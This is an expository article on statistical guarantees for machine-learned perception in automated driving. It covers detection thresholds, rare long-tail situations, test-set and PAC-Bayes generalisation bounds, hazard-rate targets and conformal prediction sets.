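# Statistical guarantees for machine-learned perception and rare driving situations

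## Learned perception, generalisation and rare driving situations

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey. Its perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a continuously updated description of its surroundings. This description consists of statements called percepts, such as "a pedestrian is in this spot". The software that plans the vehicle's path works from the percepts, so errors in the percepts carry over into the planned path. A misperception is either a false percept or a missing percept for a relevant object, and it can cause a crash even when every other part of the vehicle works as intended.

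Most perception systems contain models that developers train on examples. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that this is because nobody can specify a pedestrian in all varieties, so nobody can write rules that would always pick one out. Engineers therefore have no complete specification against which to check the result, although ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electronics, presupposes one. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, count the lack of a complete specification among the major obstacles to applying that standard to perception. Engineers therefore have to base much of the case for trusting a perception system on examples, arguing that because it gave the right output on some inputs,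 it will probably do so on others. Statisticians can make parts of that inference exact, but it is much less obvious how far those parts apply to situations that a vehicle meets rarely or has never met.

### How a detector learns

An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image. To train one, people first draw a box around every object in a large collection of images and write down its class: car, lorry, cyclist. The detector itself is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers in it. Write $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its labels and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers. Training means searching for values of $\theta$ that make the loss small:

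$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is high when the network gives the correct labels a low probability. After each batch of images, the training program shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the improvement stops.

Given a new image, the trained detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The score may not be the probability that the detection is right, so 0.9 can be read as "right nine times in ten" only if someone has checked that it is. Willers and colleagues cite earlier work that found typical networks overconfident, and a proof that some common designs can produce arbitrarily high scores on inputs far from anything in the training data.

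Developers then choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Suppose a lorry has overturned on a motorway in fog and lies across two lanes. Nearly all the lorries in the training images are upright and in clear air, and the detector gives this one a box with a score of 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 discards the box, so the planning software receives no percept of the lorry. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps the box, but also keeps many boxes around shadows and patches of spray, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway is dangerous too. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate (the fraction of real objects that the detector fails to report) but adds false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms.

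Neither number measures danger directly. Willers and colleagues describe a car at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. This miss almost certainly does not matter, yet the common metrics count it the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. A miss that lasts for several frames in a row is also far more serious than a single missed frame, which tracking software can bridge.

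### Existence, class and state

Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a perception system's output into three kinds. In the lorry example, existence uncertainty is about whether there is anything solid in the fog. Classification uncertainty is about whether the object is a lorry, a bridge pier or a building beyond the bend. State uncertainty is about where the object is and how it moves, such as whether the lorry is 60 or 90 metres away and whether it is at rest or still sliding.

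*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes state uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible true states of, for example, a pedestrian who is standing still. Some perception software computes this distribution, but when software gives only a single best estimate, engineers have to work out from past tests how far off it tends to be.

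Uncertainty about whether an object exists is harder to handle than uncertainty about its position. An error in position has a size, so a planner can allow for it by leaving a margin around the object, but it cannot leave a margin around an object missing from the list of detections. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) therefore treats existence as a separate class of uncertainty, and includes objects at the edge of the sensors' field of view as well as those inside it. The form of a useful guarantee also depends on the kind of uncertainty. SafeTRANS (2023), a German network of companies and researchers concerned with the safety of transport systems, held a workshop on guarantees for perception. The organisers asked for confidence levels on existence and class, and for bounds on location, distance and velocity.

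### From the examples to the road

Generalisation is a model's performance on inputs not used in its training. Statisticians analyse it by assuming that inputs are drawn from a distribution, which assigns each possible input a probability. The model's error rate is the probability that its output is wrong for an input drawn from that distribution.

Most guarantees assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same source. Driving data easily violate this assumption because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand frames from one foggy drive therefore carry much less information than ten thousand frames from ten thousand drives. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note that the makers of Cityscapes, a public collection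 of street images, assigned each city to only one portion of the data so that near copies of a test image could not appear in training.

Some guarantees need only exchangeability, a weaker condition than i.i.d. Examples are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely, so the new example could have appeared anywhere among the old ones. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable. Images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive are exchangeable too. They are not independent, because each draw changes which images remain, but every order is equally likely.

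The source is not easy to define for a vehicle. Engineers start from the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they design the vehicle. If the domain of a motorway system includes fog, then it includes the overturned lorry in fog, and the manufacturer cannot blame the conditions if the system misses it. But an operational design domain is a description in words, and it does not specify how often situations occur or what sensor data they produce. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of situations, as people describe them, from the distribution of sensor data that those situations produce. One overturned lorry in fog can produce countless different images.

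Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a vehicle encounters in use are distributed differently from the training or test examples. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Ageing sensors and changing seasons also shift the distribution, as would a new camera that renders fog differently from the one that recorded the training images.

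Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given kind of situation, and safety engineers commonly express risk as exposure multiplied by severity. For an overturned lorry in fog, exposure is tiny and severity is near the maximum. It is one of a great many rare, severe situations that together form the long tail. If there are 10,000 kinds of these situations, and a vehicle meets each kind once in 100 million kilometres, it meets one of them every 10,000 kilometres on average. A large fleet would meet such situations every day, but its engineers might wait years for a second example of any particular kind.

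### Two questions in one phrase

In November 2017 Martin Fränzle, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg, gave a talk titled *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning* at an industry meeting of SafeTRANS (2017) in Berlin. In the abstract, Fränzle proposed combining known statistical guarantees about "the generalization ability from individual data points" with the vehicle's functional architecture and with constraints on what exists in the physical world and how it can move.

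A lorry cannot vanish between two frames, and a radar may return an echo where the camera image is grey. An engineer who can write such facts down may be able to prove a property of the whole vehicle that the detector alone does not have. Fränzle described traditional safety mechanisms as a bridge over the wide gap between how well perception performs and how safe the driving function has to be.

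The phrase about individual data points can mean two things, and people slide between them.

On one reading, the individual data points are the examples already collected, and the question is what a finite number of them proves about all future inputs. An answer might be "with 95% confidence, the error rate on inputs from this source is below 1%." The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and computed a bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. The bound applies to the error rate across all inputs from the source, not to any particular future image.

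On the other reading, the data point is the new frame that the camera has just recorded, with a grey shape in it, and the promise is about the output for that frame. The guarantee might take the form of a prediction set, a short list such as "lorry, bridge pier or building" with a stated probability of containing the correct answer. The word "from" in Fränzle's wording fits the first reading better, though the car's passengers presumably care more about the second.

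They should still ask what kind of promise it is. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the catch with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and whose predicted ranges are right 95% of the time. That figure can be perfectly true of all patients taken together while the ranges are wrong for every patient under 25, so long as older patients make up the difference. A guarantee that holds on average over all inputs is a marginal guarantee. One that holds for a given input, or for a given kind of situation, is a conditional guarantee. If $C(X)$ is the prediction set for input $X$, $Y$ is the true answer and $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of error, the two are

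$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The left-hand promise is about a new input, and it is still only an average. For the lorry the difference is nearly everything. Let $p_k$ be the share of inputs that come from situation $k$, and $r_k$ the error rate within that situation. The overall error rate is

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, r_k .$$

If one image in a million shows an overturned lorry in fog and the detector misses every one, these misses add only 0.000001 to $R$. A marginal guarantee of 99%, or even 99.99%, can still hold. The conditional guarantee would prevent this if it held for every input, but no useful method can provide that without assumptions about the distribution.

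SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), to which Fränzle contributed, describes a different ambition. It points out that a person who finds a vehicle uncontrollable in one situation knows at once that it would also be uncontrollable at higher speeds and with heavier loads. Physical laws let the person generalise from one data point to infinitely many, regardless of how often the new cases occur. This ability would be very useful for rare driving situations, but the roadmap adds that researchers do not yet understand this form of generalisation well for learning algorithms.

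### Random test sets and rare situations

Three years after the Berlin talk, Fränzle returned to statistics at a SafeTRANS (2020) meeting on guarantees for object detection and classification. Engineers only partly understand why perception systems fail and how an error spreads through the vehicle, so they cannot yet model the causes of failure rigorously. Statistical testing requires no theory of these causes, which makes it look like an easy alternative. In *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee*, Fränzle asked whether it is as simple as it seems.

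Four years later, when announcing another meeting, SafeTRANS (2024) still held that traditional methods cannot demonstrate the required level of safety for systems with AI components. Manufacturers have gone ahead with combinations of methods. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind the regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself under limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over. The framework includes statistical learning and Bayesian data analysis alongside more traditional engineering.

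A test result carries over to the road only if the test images are i.i.d. draws from what the vehicle will meet, but random draws hardly ever contain rare situations. If one image in a million shows an overturned lorry in fog, a random test set of a million images has a 37% chance of containing none. Willers and colleagues, who worked at the car supplier Bosch, listed unknown behaviour in rare critical situations among nine safety concerns about deep learning in perception. They judge it practically impossible to drive enough hours to capture such situations by chance.

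Engineers deliberately add rare situations to test sets. If 1,000 images in a test set of 100,000 show an overturned lorry in fog, this situation makes up 1% of the set, which is 10,000 times its share on the road. The error rate measured on this set is therefore not the error rate on any actual road, and the statistical guarantee no longer applies there.

Willers and colleagues extend the i.i.d. requirement to the training data, which is stricter than necessary for interpreting a test result. If the test images are drawn at random from the road and were not used in training, the measured error rate is a fair estimate whatever the developers trained on. Developers can therefore add as many images of rare situations, such as overturned lorries, to the training set as they like, but adding extra ones to the test set would conflict with random sampling.

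For situations that somebody has thought of, the engineer can partly solve the problem by testing each kind separately, estimating $r_k$ for it, and combining the estimates with the true shares $p_k$ in the sum above. Abrecht and colleagues, who revised the list of concerns and extended it to fourteen, similarly argue that safety evaluation needs several test sets and slices of them, which need not be i.i.d. with respect to the operational design domain. Otherwise, good results on many easy images can hide poor results on the hard ones in the average. The separate estimate for overturned lorries in fog is also the closest that testing can come to a conditional guarantee. However, it requires a representative sample of such scenes, and a few lorries laid on their sides at a test track probably don't provide one. The combined estimate also requires the shares $p_k$, which are hard to measure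 for the rare situations that matter here.

Situations of a kind that nobody has listed are the larger difficulty. People sort situations by meaning (lorry, fog, night), but the network's output depends on pixel values, and Willers and colleagues consider it hardly possible to tell in advance which situations are rare and critical at the pixel level. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare case is not always difficult, even if the training data contained nothing like it. The detector may handle the overturned lorry correctly and fail on an ordinary van with an odd reflection on its rear doors. Engineers can write a targeted test for the lorry, but Willers and colleagues conclude that they will find failures like the one with the van only by chance, in randomly collected field data, and that no feasible amount of driving covers the whole range of situations.

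## What a set of test images proves about the average error rate

After training a detector, a team can freeze it and test it on $n$ new images drawn at random from the source the team cares about. The team decides beforehand what counts as an error, for instance missing any pedestrian within 50 metres. People label the images, and the team runs the detector once on each, recording 1 if it made an error and 0 if it did not. If the detector makes an error on $k$ images, the measured error rate is $k/n$. The true error rate $R$ is unknown, and the team wants to know how far above $k/n$ it could be.

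Seldin (2026) explains in the textbook *Machine Learning* that if nobody used the test images to choose the model, and the images are i.i.d., the recorded errors behave like flips of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability $R$. The team only has to estimate $R$, so a network with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is no harder to test than a simple rule.

### From counted errors to a bound

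Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured rate falls short of the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\left(R - \frac{k}{n} \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a value $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Seldin applies this to $\exp(\lambda D)$, where $D$ is the total shortfall over all $n$ images and $\lambda$ is any positive number. Because the images are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of $n$ separate means, and each of them is at most $\exp(\lambda^2/8)$. The probability is then at most $\exp(n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon)$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, and that gives the inequality. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ turns it into a bound that holds with confidence $1-\delta$:

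$$R \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it wasteful for small error rates, which fluctuate much less than rates near one half. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. It is the error rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

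$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With no errors at all, the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$. For $\delta = 0.05$ the solution is very close to $\ln(20)/n$, and since $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, statisticians call this the rule of three: after $n$ trials without an error, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The difference between the two methods is large for 100,000 images:

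| Errors in 100,000 images | Measured error rate | Hoeffding bound (95%) | Clopper–Pearson bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.39% | 0.0030% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.39% | 0.0047% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.40% | 0.017% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.49% | 0.118% |

To show that an error rate is below one in a million, a team needs three million error-free images with the rule of three, and about 1.5 trillion with Hoeffding's inequality. (The same arithmetic, applied to kilometres, makes a low fatality rate so expensive to demonstrate by driving.)

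Both bounds apply only to the source from which the team drew the images. Seldin shows that Hoeffding's inequality also holds for images drawn without replacement from a fixed archive, but $R$ is then the error rate over the archive. Drawing more images from the archive cannot show whether it resembles conditions on the road.

### What an error-free test leaves possible

Suppose the detector makes no error on 100,000 i.i.d. road images. With 95% confidence its error rate is below 3 in 100,000, which sounds excellent. Now take a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 images, and suppose the detector fails in it every time. The test contains no image of this situation with probability

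$$(1 - 0.00001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37,$$

so more than a third of such tests would fail to reveal a detector that is completely blind to it. The bound is still true in those cases, since the blindness barely moves the average.

The general rule follows from the earlier sum over situations, $R = \sum_k p_k r_k$. No term in the sum is negative, so a situation with share $q$ and error rate $r$ contributes $qr \le R$. If a test has established that $R \le e$, then

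$$r \le \frac{e}{q}.$$

Here $e$ is 0.00003, so the detector's error rate can be as high as 3% in a situation that makes up 1 image in 1,000, and as high as 30% in one that makes up 1 in 10,000. For situations rarer than 3 in 100,000, the rule gives no limit.

The combined share of all situations in which the detector always fails, including those nobody has thought of, also cannot exceed $e$. An average bound therefore limits how much of the driving such situations can make up, even when they are unknown. The limit is weak for a vehicle, though, because at ten images a second, 3 in 100,000 is about one image an hour.

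Getting a useful limit for a rare situation this way takes a very large test set. If overturned lorries in fog make up one image in a million, and the team wants to show that the detector misses at most 10% of them, it needs $e = 0.0000001$, which takes 30 million images without an error. About 30 of those images would show overturned lorries in fog. Testing the detector on just 30 independent, representative images of overturned lorries in fog, again without an error, gives the same limit, since $3/30$ is 10%. The larger test set's only advantage here is that random sampling supplies representative images of lorries without anyone having to define "representative" or know in advance that lorries matter.

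None of this is a promise about the next image, which takes different methods.

### Bounds computed from training images

Theorists look for bounds on the average error rate that need only the training images, partly because labelled test images are expensive and training sets are usually much larger. They have also long wanted to explain why networks with more parameters than training examples generalise at all.

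The trouble is that training selects the model because it does well on those images. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Uniform convergence deals with the problem by bounding the luck of all candidates at once. In the form that Kaindl and Kramer (2020) give in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, the true error of every model in a class is at most its training error plus one margin for the whole class. For a class of $M$ models the margin is easy to derive. Allow each model a failure probability of $\delta/M$ in Hoeffding's inequality, and the chance that the bound fails for any of them is at most $\delta$:

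$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every model } h,$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the training error. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 25.6 million parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, $\ln M$ is about 570 million. The public ImageNet collection has about 1.28 million training images, and the margin comes out at roughly 1,490%. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

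More refined measures of the size of a class can replace $\ln M$, but they can't give a small margin that holds for the whole class if it contains networks that memorise. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such networks by training six-layer networks on pictures of digits with an extra penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images of the same digit. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of guessing. Any margin that covers both these networks and useful ones must be close to 90 percentage points.

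PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single margin with one that depends on the result of training. Before seeing the data, the statistician chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over all possible networks. After training, the statistician chooses a second distribution $\rho$, typically the trained network with random noise added to its parameters. The average error of networks drawn from $\rho$ then satisfies, with confidence $1-\delta$,

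$$R(\rho) \le \hat R(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $\rho$ differs from $\pi$. If $\pi$ gives equal weight to $M$ networks and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence equals $\ln M$ and the bound is no better than one from uniform convergence. The bound improves when many networks near the trained one work about equally well, because $\rho$ can then spread its weight over them, which makes the divergence small.

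Large networks often tolerate too little noise for this to work. Göring and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the parameters of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) dropped to 67%. Less noise would keep the accuracy but increase the divergence, which also grows with the number of parameters. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) includes a network with 4.2 million parameters that misclassifies 0.82% of 10,000 held-out images. The classical PAC-Bayes bound for it is 946.8%, while the paper's new bound, which does not depend on the number of parameters, is 8.78%.

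Non-vacuous bounds have existed since 2017, at first mostly for small problems and altered networks. In the comparison by Göring and colleagues, the best earlier PAC-Bayes bound for handwritten digits is 2.3%, against a test error of 1.4%, but it holds for a network with random noise in its parameters. For unmodified networks, *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports a bound of 17.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 5.8%. Göring and colleagues improved this to 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%.

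The method is quite different from PAC-Bayes. It splits the training images into five parts and trains five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each network, a simple classifier labels images by looking up the most similar training images, using the network's internal representation to compare them. The method counts how often this classifier mislabels the left-out images, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with the final one trained on everything. The final network can be wrong only where at least one of these three things happens, so adding the bounds on how often each happens gives a bound on its error rate.

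All three counts use images that the relevant network did not train on, so this is a test-set bound in a more complicated form. Göring and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they place their proof in the hold-out tradition. Their third count uses the standard CIFAR-10 test images without the labels. For certifying a finished detector, it is much better to use the labels and count errors directly. A test error of 4.3% on those 10,000 images gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 4.7%.

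*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) applies a different formula to 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, some of them much larger. The largest have more than 600 million parameters. The method divides the space of images into 200 regions and adds to the training error an amount computed from the number of training images in each region. The resulting bounds are between 30% and 56%, while the test errors are between 12% and 30%.

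The theorem behind this formula cannot be correct as stated. The formula adds the same amount to the training error of any model, about 26.5 percentage points with the best division into regions. A program that stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong answer for anything else has zero training error, so the formula implies a true error below about 26.5%, but its true error is close to 100%. Than and Phan state the theorem for models that may depend on the training data, which includes this program. The reported figures are above the test errors of all 30 networks, but they should not count as guarantees.

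One recent title invites a different misunderstanding. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, which Li and Xu (2026) published in May 2026, might seem to offer guarantees for individual inputs. The "points" are trained models. Where uniform convergence has one margin for a whole class, Li and Xu give each trained network $f$ its own complexity $d(f)$, and prove bounds of the form

$$R(f) - \hat R(f) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d(f) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

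The left-hand side still contains an average over all inputs, so the $e/q$ rule applies to it. A network with a very small $d(f)$ could miss every overturned lorry in fog. In practice, computing the compressed version of the bound from the training images alone also requires a condition on the learned features, and Li and Xu leave open the question of when that condition holds.

### When the assumptions fail

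Hoeffding's proof requires independent samples. Seldin notes that for dependent data the measured average may not even converge to the true one. Consecutive video frames are an obvious example. Suppose the 100,000 error-free images come from 100 drives of 1,000 frames each, and the frames of a drive mostly succeed or fail together. The team then has closer to 100 independent samples than 100,000, and the rule of three gives 3%, not 0.003%. A safe approach is to treat each drive as one sample. After 100 independent drives without an error, the team can make only the much weaker claim that fewer than about 3% of drives contain one.

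Reusing a test set is a subtler mistake, because the images stay the same. Seldin points out that if a team tests two detectors and picks the one with fewer errors, the winner's score is biased because the team used the test set to choose it. The correction is small if the list of models is fixed in advance. With 1,000 candidates, an error-free result gives an upper bound on the error rate of $\ln(20{,}000)/n$, or about $9.9/n$, instead of $3/n$. But developers rarely work from a fixed list. They look at the images the detector got wrong, collect more like them, retrain and test again, and after enough rounds they have in effect trained the detector to pass that test. Seldin advises setting fresh data aside until the final evaluation.

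Wrong labels limit how low an error rate a test can certify. The detector can be wrong only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so its true error rate is at most the disagreement rate plus the label error rate. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a detector that matches every label on 100,000 images can be certified only to an error rate of at most about 0.103%, and nearly all of that comes from the labels. This matters most where people and detectors make the same mistakes. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, the detector's miss counts as a success.

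Adding hand-picked rare scenes to the training data does not invalidate a test-set bound, as long as none are added to the test set. It does invalidate bounds computed from the training images, such as uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes bounds, because these require the training images to be a random sample of road scenes. An engineer who adds a thousand images of overturned lorries to the training data has very likely improved the detector, but can no longer use such bounds to limit its error rate on the road.

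*Generalization in Machine Learning via Analytical Learning Theory* (Kawaguchi, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound on the average error without statistical assumptions, so it holds for any data set, however it was collected. The margin is how strongly the model's loss varies, multiplied by how far the data set departs from the true distribution of inputs. Because nobody knows the true distribution, Kawaguchi and colleagues bring back the i.i.d. assumption to put a number on the second factor.

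### From error rates to hazard rates

Safety engineers work with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency of a dangerous event that they accept, usually per hour. In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer proposed a way to connect this rate to a model's error rate. Developers would train a model, measure its error and compute a generalisation bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data and repeat. If it was low enough, they would use it in the hazard analysis of the whole system, much as they use the failure probability of a hardware part. Using the bound instead of the measured error makes the analysis more cautious.

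Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerable rate is one miss per ten million hours, and that every 100 hours the vehicle meets an obstacle it must detect. It may then miss at most 1 obstacle in 100,000, and showing this by the rule of three requires 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. A bound of 12.4%, the best one above for an unmodified network trained on CIFAR-10, would exceed the target by a factor of 12,400. Kaindl and Kramer called their paper a vision and admitted that the bounds available at the time were off by orders of magnitude. They also recognized that adding edge cases in each round can invalidate the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. Their loop also has the reuse problem unless every round gets fresh test images.

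Researchers in Bremen have worked out a test for a related case, driverless freight trains that must detect obstacles on the track at up to 120 km/h. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) adopt a tolerable rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour and conclude that a single channel based on machine learning cannot reach it. In their calculations, three modules combined can reach it, provided that the two channels in each module fail independently. The neural network in each channel can then have a fairly high error rate. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider a probability of about 4% for a missed obstacle sufficient, provided that the margin of error and the chance that the bound is wrong are both around 0.001. To meet these conditions,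 simple random sampling would need roughly 370,000 independent images.

Peleska and colleagues also use the network's internal structure in their test. They first divide the possible images into classes, so that any image can be gradually changed into any other in its class without changing the network's output along the way. They then draw random batches of images, each large enough to include every known class at least once, and count the missed obstacles in each batch. They calculate an upper confidence limit from the mean and spread of these counts. They add to this limit an estimate of the probability that an image belongs to a class not yet found, and assume that the network misses the obstacle in all such images.

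That last step is the most interesting part of the design for rare situations, since most test reports make no allowance for what the testers have not seen. But it covers only images that the sampling could have produced. Gleirscher and colleagues assume a large database of obstacles on tracks from which one can draw independently, so the calculation gives any kind of obstacle missing from the database a probability of zero. Rare classes also require large batches. Drawing until every class has appeared, known as the coupon collector's problem, takes about 7,500 images on average for 1,000 equally common classes. If just one class has a share of one in a million, the average is at least a million.

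## What can be promised about one new image: prediction sets and selective answers

Planning software cannot determine from a model's 1% error rate whether the model is wrong about a particular image. Two families of methods address this by letting the model either return a set of possible answers, which grows when the image is hard, or decline to answer. Both provide guarantees about a new image and need labelled examples kept out of training.

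### From scores to a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into prediction sets with a chosen coverage, which is the probability that a set contains the true answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. The version in common use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a paper from 2002. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$ it works as follows:

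1. Train the model and choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the input $x$ badly.
2. Collect $n$ new labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the score of each one with its true answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

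Suppose a classifier gives each class a number between 0 and 1, and the score of a class is one minus that number. A team wants 90% coverage, so $\alpha = 0.1$, and has 999 calibration images. Then $k = 1000 \times 0.9 = 900$. If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a number of at least 0.15. A grey shape in fog might get 0.35 for lorry, 0.30 for bridge pier, 0.20 for building and less than 0.15 for anything else. Its set is "lorry, bridge pier or building", while a car in sunshine that gets 0.97 for car has the set "car".

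The same method works for distances. If the score is the error in metres and the 900th smallest error is 4, an estimate of 60 metres becomes a range from 56 to 64. A drawback is that the range is equally wide in fog and in sunshine. The usual remedy, described in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022), is to divide each error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that input, so that the range widens where the model is unsure.

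### Why the coverage holds

The proof needs only exchangeability and a count of ranks. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ the score of the new image with its true answer. The set contains the true answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$, although $S_{n+1}$ is unknown when the image arrives.

Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, every order of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely, so $S_{n+1}$ has the same chance of being the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. It is below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Therefore

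$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

Rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, so it is at or just above the level the team asked for. With 999 images and no ties, the coverage is exactly 900/1000, and ties can only increase it.

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. Even a classifier that outputs random numbers gets 90% coverage, but its sets are too long to be useful. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence of good perception, and it means little unless the set sizes are reported too. The argument does require keeping the calibration images out of training, because otherwise their scores, and therefore the threshold, would be too low.

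### What the 90% refers to

The probability in the proof is taken over both the calibration set and the new image. If a team repeated the whole exercise many times, each time drawing 999 calibration images, setting a threshold and drawing one new image, the new image's prediction set would contain the true answer in 90% of the repetitions.

In practice, a team calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on millions of images, so its coverage on those images depends on which 999 calibration images it drew. If the examples are i.i.d., the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. When each score is replaced by its percentile among all possible scores, the calibration scores become 999 independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the 900th smallest of them, which follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is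 0.0095, so about 95% of teams get coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 calibration images, the range is roughly 83% to 95%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a team can guarantee coverage for its own threshold by choosing a slightly higher one. With 999 calibration images, setting the threshold at the 916th smallest score gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. This is equivalent to the Clopper–Pearson calculation for test sets. It requires i.i.d. examples, whereas the guarantee on average coverage requires only exchangeability.

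The 90% guarantee is also marginal, which means it is an average over all images and not the chance that the set for this particular image is right. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, sets that cover 98% of the clear images and 18% of the foggy ones still cover exactly 90% overall.

Sometimes this is obvious from the output. If the 900th smallest score is 0.4, the set contains only classes with a number of at least 0.6. An image whose best class gets 0.5 then has an empty set, which is certainly wrong. The guarantee still holds, because such images count among the 10%.

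### Bounding the miss rate

An object gets a prediction set for its class only if the detector has drawn a box around it, so engineers also need a guarantee on the miss rate. Conformal risk control provides one by replacing the error "the set excludes the true answer" with any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the output grows.

For a detector, let $\lambda$ control how many boxes it keeps: it keeps every box that scores at least $1-\lambda$. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the fraction of real objects in calibration image $i$ that the kept boxes miss, and $\hat R(\lambda)$ the average of these fractions over all $n$ images. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average is slightly below the target:

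$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}\right\}.$$

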